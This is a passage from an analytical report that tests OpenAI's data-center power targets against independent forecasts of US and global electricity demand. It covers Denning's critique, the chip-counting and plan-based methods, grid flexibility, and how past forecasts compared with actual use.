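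It is unclear how far, if at all, OpenAI had scaled back its plans when it gave investors a lower figure in February. Altman's figure was the total cost of owning 30 GW, which would include costs after 2030. OpenAI was also still planning 30 GW two months after giving investors the lower figure.

### Denning's case against 250 GW

The energy columnist Liam Denning (2025) argues in *Altman’s AI Power Grab Is Tone Deaf and Infeasible* that Altman's goal is out of reach. He assumes that such data centers would need plants that can run on demand, which in practice means gas. He cites the analyst Hugh Wynne, who found that the fastest sustained rate of gas construction in the past 15 years was 12.5 GW a year. If developers doubled that rate immediately and kept it up for eight years, they would build 200 GW, which would support less than 200 GW of data centers because turbines do not run constantly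 at full capacity. In the full column, reprinted in the Taipei Times, Denning puts the cost of the turbines at $450 billion and says that OpenAI's competitors want dozens of gigawatts each.

In the same column, Denning recalls that US companies built more than 200 GW of gas plants in the first decade of the 2000s, a boom that Wynne's 15-year window leaves out. They averaged over 20 GW a year, so doubling the recent rate would only slightly exceed what the industry has done before. Denning cites the boom as a warning, because demand then stopped growing and much of the independent power industry went bankrupt.

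Denning also compares a worldwide goal with US construction, and he leaves out solar and batteries, which are most of the capacity the US now builds. Including solar helps less than its capacity suggests, because at a 25% capacity factor, supplying 250 GW of constant demand would take 1,000 GW of panels, plus enough batteries to last through the night. His conclusion still seems right for the US, and probably for the world by 2033, since everyone else would be buying turbines and transformers too.

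Denning would rather see AI companies use power flexibly. He cites a Duke University analysis that found data centers could free up about 100 GW of existing capacity by adjusting their consumption for a handful of hours a year. OpenAI agrees with him on this point, and said in its September 2025 blueprint that it was already designing systems that could take AI model training offline at short notice.

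The best argument on OpenAI's side is that demand has kept exceeding forecasts. According to the blueprint, ChatGPT's message volume was doubling every eight months in 2025, or nearly tripling each year. Gardizy reports that OpenAI's need for servers surprised even executives at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Kim argues that Altman was right to bet big and that OpenAI's rival Anthropic would suffer for underestimating demand. He notes that usage of OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many AI models, had grown 15-fold in a year. In September 2026 OpenAI was still very short of computing power, according to a New York Times report cited by Bao and Zhang.

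Friar makes the financial version of this argument. She believes more computing power would have brought OpenAI faster growth. Its annualized revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, or about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years. This pattern fits her view, but it would look much the same if OpenAI had bought computing power as its revenue grew. At that ratio, OpenAI would need $300 billion in annual revenue for 30 GW and $2.5 trillion, about 8% of current US GDP, for 250 GW. The evidence of unmet demand makes 30 GW believable but falls far short of supporting 250 GW.

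Friar also writes that OpenAI commits money in stages as demand appears. This is sensible for the company, but a power plant takes years to build and lasts for decades, so its owner cannot adjust as easily if the demand does not come.

### OpenAI's interest as a buyer

OpenAI has a reason to prefer high estimates, because it would lose business if the country built too little capacity and would benefit from a large national building program even if its forecasts were too high. Spare capacity would tend to lower the price it pays for power, while utilities, their customers and investors could be left paying for unused plants.

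OpenAI's other requests to the government show the same interest. Park (2025), OpenAI's head of US and Canada policy, asked the Department of Energy in May for electricity tariffs designed for large, steady users such as AI data centers, along with low-interest loans and purchase guarantees. In its September blueprint, OpenAI asked the government to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put certain orders first, to give AI projects priority for gas turbines and transformers. Shortly after the October letter, Friar suggested that the government could "backstop" the financing of data centers. She soon withdrew the remark, and officials indicated they were not considering the idea, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee that November still linked her comment to OpenAI's earlier requests for tax credits and loans.

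The projections could still be right. OpenAI knows its own orders and customers better than most outside forecasters do, and its capacity grew more than ninefold in two years. Its short-range forecasts have been only somewhat too high. Gardizy's source expected 2.4 GW by the end of 2025, and Friar later reported about 1.9 GW, although the two figures may not count the same capacity.

OpenAI's contracts are better evidence of demand than its goals are, but only to the extent that it would lose money by canceling them. Under its Ohio lease, OpenAI starts paying when completed capacity becomes available. Deutscher notes that Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover up to $105 billion of the lost value if OpenAI abandons the lease and the site has to be sold. Much of the risk of a bad forecast there therefore falls on Nvidia, which also profits from selling the chips.

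OpenAI has since offered to take on more of that risk. On 5 November 2026, two days after voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI infrastructure, it repeated its promise to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need. It also pledged "financial assurances" to protect other customers if it cancels or delays a project, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). If those assurances are large enough, OpenAI will have less reason to ask for power it may not use.

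## How independent forecasts compare

Independent forecasters also expect data centers to need far more electricity. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, the IEA projects that their worldwide use will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. In November the agency forecast 1,000 TWh for 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

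On the IEA's figures, the world's data center electricity use would grow from 485 to 1,000 TWh, an increase of about 59 GW in average use, or 12 GW a year. Building 100 GW a year in the US, with the mix of plants that developers planned for 2026, would add about 21 GW of average output each year. That is 9 GW a year more than all the world's new data centers would need. But the new capacity would also have to meet other demand and replace plants that close, and some forecasters expect much faster growth in the US.

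### Counting chips

In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy funds, use equipment sales to forecast electricity demand. They start with market researchers' figures for shipments of servers and AI chips, and assume that an AI chip stays in service for five years. They then estimate each server's average power draw from its rated maximum, its idle power and how heavily it is used, and add cooling and other overhead. They estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024 and forecast that they will use 649 TWh in 2030.

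Near-term forecasts of AI chip shipments are fairly reliable, because buyers place orders six months to two years ahead. Longer-term forecasts can change a lot, and those for 2030 have fallen by as much as half since the laboratory's previous report in 2024. Revenue forecasts rose during 2025, as the market moved to fewer, more powerful chips.

The method can overstate US demand. Smith and colleagues count all custom AI chips, such as Google's, as installed in the US, although some are abroad. They also don't model shortages of grid power, so their forecast includes electricity for chips that are still in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection.

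How heavily the chips are used affects the 2030 figure more than how many there are, at least within the ranges tested. Cutting AI chip shipments by 15% lowers the figure to 578 TWh. Increasing the idle power and utilization of servers that answer users' requests from 20% to 30% raises it to 782 TWh.

### Adding up plans

EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, bases its forecast on data center projects that are planned or under construction. *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, forecasts that US data centers will use between 380 and 790 TWh in 2030. The low scenario includes most sites under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning, according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026). The high scenario includes all sites in those two groups, plus 30% of projects in early planning.

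Deciding which projects are real is difficult because developers often ask several utilities to connect the same data center, then build it wherever they can get power first. According to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, Texas alone had a queue of 438 GW in 2026. That is more than half of US peak demand.

Utilities allow for this, but probably not enough. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) added up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with FERC and found about 90 GW of growth in peak demand from data centers by 2030. It concluded that this was about 25 GW too high after comparing it with estimates from chip shipments and a database of projects.

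Plans can also miss demand. A data center that generates all its own power may never appear in a utility's forecast, and lists of projects exclude those not yet announced. EPRI therefore ends its forecast at 2030.

### Extrapolating the growth of computing

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, extrapolates from past growth. The computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, while the chips' energy efficiency was improving by a factor of 1.4, which implies that power demand grows about 64% a year. At that rate, AI data center capacity worldwide would rise from 10 GW in 2025 to 120 GW in 2030. The paper assumes that half would be in the US.

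The result depends heavily on the growth rate. The think tank RAND used 70% a year, taken from an aggressive scenario for chip production. That rate would give the US 70 GW. If investment by the largest cloud companies kept growing by 40% a year, the figure would be 50 GW. Bloomberg Intelligence expected that investment to grow by only 5% a year, which would mean 30 GW.

This method tends to overstate demand because it does not account for shortages of money, memory chips or transformers. It can also miss a sudden acceleration. EPRI warns that the individual projections "are not robust evidence about future growth", especially toward the end of the decade.

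### The forecasts side by side

The table converts each forecast to average use. S&P Global Energy's figure comes from its *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report*, and the IEA's US figure comes from Smith and colleagues. For forecasts of AI capacity, the conversion uses the 70% utilization that *Scaling Intelligence* assumes. For utilities' peak demand, it uses 80%, close to what Dominion and Duke Energy report or plan for large loads.

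| Forecaster | Date | Region | Covers | Year | Original figure | Average use (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | April 2026 | World | All data centers | 2030 | 950 TWh | 108 |
| IEA | Nov. 2026 | World | All data centers | 2030 | 1,000 TWh | 114 |
| IEA | Early 2025 | US | All data centers | 2030 | About 430 TWh | 49 |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | US | All data centers | 2030 | 649 TWh (521–843) | 74 (59–96) |
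| Blanford and colleagues | Early 2026 | US | All data centers | 2030 | 380–790 TWh | 43–90 |
| S&P Global Energy | 2026 | US | All data centers | 2030 | 728 TWh | 83 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | Aug. 2025 | US | AI only | 2030 | Over 50 GW of capacity | Over 35 |
| Same, at RAND's growth rate | Aug. 2025 | US | AI only | 2030 | 70 GW of capacity | 49 |
| Utilities, from Wilson and colleagues | Nov. 2025 | US | All data centers, growth only | 2030 | 90 GW of peak demand | 72 |

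Some of these forecasts agree more closely than they seem to. Subtracting 25 GW from the utilities' 90 GW leaves 65 GW of peak demand, or 52 GW of average use. Smith and colleagues get the same 52 GW of growth between 2024 and 2030 by counting chips.

Forecasters also disagree about how much electricity data centers use today. S&P Global Energy puts US use at 366 TWh in 2025, nearly double the laboratory's 192 TWh for the year before. One year of growth cannot explain that difference, so the two must be counting different things or assuming different utilization. S&P expects use to double by 2030, while the laboratory expects it to more than triple, so their 2030 figures are fairly close. Forecasts with similar 2030 figures can therefore imply very different needs for new supply.

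Figures in gigawatts can also be confusing because the power that data centers "need" can mean either their average use or the grid capacity they request. Data centers use only about half of the capacity they request, because they need backup connections and room for maintenance. At that rate, the laboratory's figure of 74 GW of average use in 2030 would require 148 GW of grid connections, which would grow by 17.4 GW a year. The IEA notes that operators often request oversized connections at first and fill the buildings with servers over time.

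Efficiency is especially hard to forecast. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But video generation, extended reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

### Does 100 GW a year follow?

Growth of 52 GW over six years is about 8.7 GW a year. With the 2026 mix of plants, supplying it would take roughly 40 GW of new capacity a year. Even RAND's growth rate would add only about 9 GW of average AI use a year in the US. **No independent forecast here needs 100 GW a year for data centers alone.**

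Baseline demand and retirements would have to account for the rest of the target. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in the US and most of Canada, listed over 105 GW of possible retirements in the next ten years, or about 10 GW a year, Utility Dive reported in January 2026. If those plants would otherwise run half the time, replacing each year's retirements would take about 5 GW of average output.

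Forecasts of total electricity use differ far more than forecasts for data centers. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that US use will rise by close to 2% a year to 2030. EPRI expects 2% to 3.6%, depending on how many data centers open. Smith and colleagues read NERC's forecast as implying growth of more than 30% between 2024 and 2030, and the utilities' forecasts imply 32% in five years.

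The table starts from US electricity use of about 4,200 TWh a year. The last column includes the 5 GW for retirements and applies the 21% average output of the 2026 mix.

| Forecast of total US use | Average growth a year (GW) | New capacity needed a year (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | 10 | About 70 |
| EPRI, low to high | 10–18 | About 70–110 |
| NERC, from Smith and colleagues | 26 | About 150 |
| Utilities, from Wilson and colleagues | 31 | About 170 |

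OpenAI's figure of 100 GW a year is within the range of the forecasts, near EPRI's high scenario. It is too much if the IEA is right and far too little if the utilities are. Which it turns out to be depends mostly on demand outside data centers. Smith and colleagues calculate that NERC's forecast implies 926 TWh of growth outside data centers, twice the growth they expect from data centers.

That 926 TWh is probably too high. It assumes that NERC and the laboratory expect the same growth from data centers, but NERC works from utilities' forecasts, which appear to include more data centers. Wilson and colleagues attribute 55% of the growth in peak demand to data centers, about 20% to factories, 5% to oil, gas and mining, and 20% to homes, electric vehicles and other uses. Some of the factory demand is also doubtful, such as the 8 GW of demand Texas expected from hydrogen production, which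 depends partly on federal policy.

How much capacity the country needs depends just as much on what it builds. EPRI finds that natural gas would be the cheapest main source of new supply under current policies. Per gigawatt of capacity, a gas plant typically averages more than twice the output of the 2026 mix, so a mostly gas program would need less than half as much capacity for the same output. The turbine shortage makes such a program unlikely soon.

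Planners also have to meet peak demand, and on this measure the target is closer to what utilities forecast. Utilities expect peak demand to grow by 166 GW by 2030, or 33 GW a year, and replacing retiring plants raises the need to about 44 GW a year. If batteries and gas plants can deliver 85% of their nameplate capacity at a summer peak, and wind and solar 25%, building 100 GW of the 2026 mix would supply about 46 GW, almost exactly what is needed.

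This calculation comes closest to deriving OpenAI's figure from independent data, but it accepts the utilities' forecasts without adjustment. With Wilson and colleagues' correction for data centers, about 85 GW a year would be enough. The result also depends on the assumed percentages, since solar panels contribute nothing to a winter peak before sunrise, and NERC expects winter demand to grow even faster than summer demand.

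### Using the spare room on the grid

Peak demand lasts only a few hours at a time. Wilson and colleagues put average US demand at about 60% of the peak, which leaves many plants idle for much of the year. Data centers that can cut their power use during peaks could draw on some of that idle capacity.

The main study of this idea is *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), the Duke University analysis by Tyler Norris and colleagues that Denning cited. The researchers took several years of hourly demand from 22 grid areas covering about 95% of US peak demand. They added a constant new load to each area and calculated how often that load would have to be cut back to keep total demand below the highest level the area had already served.

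| Share of yearly use the new load gives up | New load the existing system could serve |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

At 0.5%, the new load would have to cut its power use during about 177 hours a year, usually for around two hours at a time and often only partially. The 98 GW is almost twice the 52 GW of data center growth that the Berkeley laboratory expects by 2030. In theory, the existing system could supply flexible data centers without new plants to meet peak demand.

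In practice, the grid has less spare capacity than the study estimates, because the study leaves out limits on transmission. A region can have enough power plants and still be unable to deliver their output to a particular site. New factories and electric vehicles would compete for the same spare capacity, and each power plant that retires reduces it. It can also be used only once, whereas OpenAI's target repeats every year. Serving 98 GW around the clock would take about 850 TWh a year, so existing plants would have to generate roughly a fifth more electricity and burn much more fuel.

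Data center owners also have to agree to cut their grid use. AI chips are expensive, and companies short of computing power will not want to leave them idle, though they could switch to on-site batteries or generators. EPRI's modeling leaves out the benefits of flexibility, so it may overstate how many power plants a given number of data centers would need. Skinner (2026) reports in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* that grid operators can already seek federal authority in an emergency to order large users onto backup generators as a last resort.

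### Forecasts and actual use

Forecasts that add up plans have risen fastest. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* projects that summer peak demand will grow by 224 GW over ten years, up from 132 GW in the 2024 edition. Wilson and colleagues' total for five-year growth rose from 64 to 166 GW over the same period. EPRI raised its data center forecast by about 60% between 2024 and 2026 because developers had announced many more projects.

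Forecasts based on equipment have changed less than those based on plans. The IEA's central projection in April 2026 was close to the one it made a year earlier. The agency thought bottlenecks had made the fastest near-term growth less likely. One of these is a shortage of memory chips, which it expects to last until at least the end of 2027. Smith and colleagues now expect 464 TWh in 2028, in the middle of the range their laboratory gave in 2024. Developers can announce a project much faster than chipmakers can supply the chips for it, which makes the steep rise in the plan-based forecasts look less convincing.

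The IEA found that data centers' worldwide electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, in line with its projections, and that use by AI-focused data centers rose by 50%. The US record is less clear. Smith and colleagues' estimate of US use in 2024 is at the low end of their laboratory's earlier range, partly because companies had received fewer AI chips than reported.

The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* reports that data centers' share of US demand grew faster than expected, from 4.4% in 2023 to about 7%. Much of that increase probably comes from switching between two ways of counting, because the 4.4% is the Berkeley laboratory's figure and the 7% is the IEA's. The laboratory's figure for 2024 is 4.7%, and adding the roughly 40 TWh by which US data centers' consumption grew in 2025 would bring it to about 5.5%.

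Total US demand is growing much more slowly than utilities forecast. It rose by about 2% in 2025, and the EIA expects another 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). The EIA expects the commercial sector, which includes data centers, to grow faster, by 3.7% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027. If the EIA is right, reaching the level the utilities forecast would require total demand to grow by more than 8% a year from 2028 to 2030, a pace the US last sustained in the 1950s.

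The EIA also expects growth in power generation to slow. EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026) reports an expected rise of 2.7% in 2026, to almost 4,390 TWh, and 1.2% in 2027. These increases equal about 13 GW of average output in 2026 and 6 GW in 2027, compared with the 21 GW that OpenAI's target would add each year. Growth may be slow even if demand is strong, because a data center that cannot get a grid connection uses no electricity.

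Warnings of shortages have eased somewhat at the national level. In its January assessment, NERC saw high risks within five years in Texas, the Midwest, PJM's territory and parts of the Northwest. The consultancy Grid Strategies agreed that margins were tightening but judged the risk less severe after counting more of the available generation and imports. NERC found no high-risk regions for the summer of 2026, although analysts in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) called this a reprieve.

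Some regions still face a shortage. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) reports an Ascend Analytics estimate that over 80% of the large new loads seeking a connection in Texas will have no matching generation by 2030, though many of those loads may never be built. PJM's shortfall is harder to dismiss. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that PJM's capacity auction for 2028–29 ended about 6.8 GW below the amount it needs for reliability. Building 100 GW nationwide would help PJM only if some of it were built where PJM could use it.
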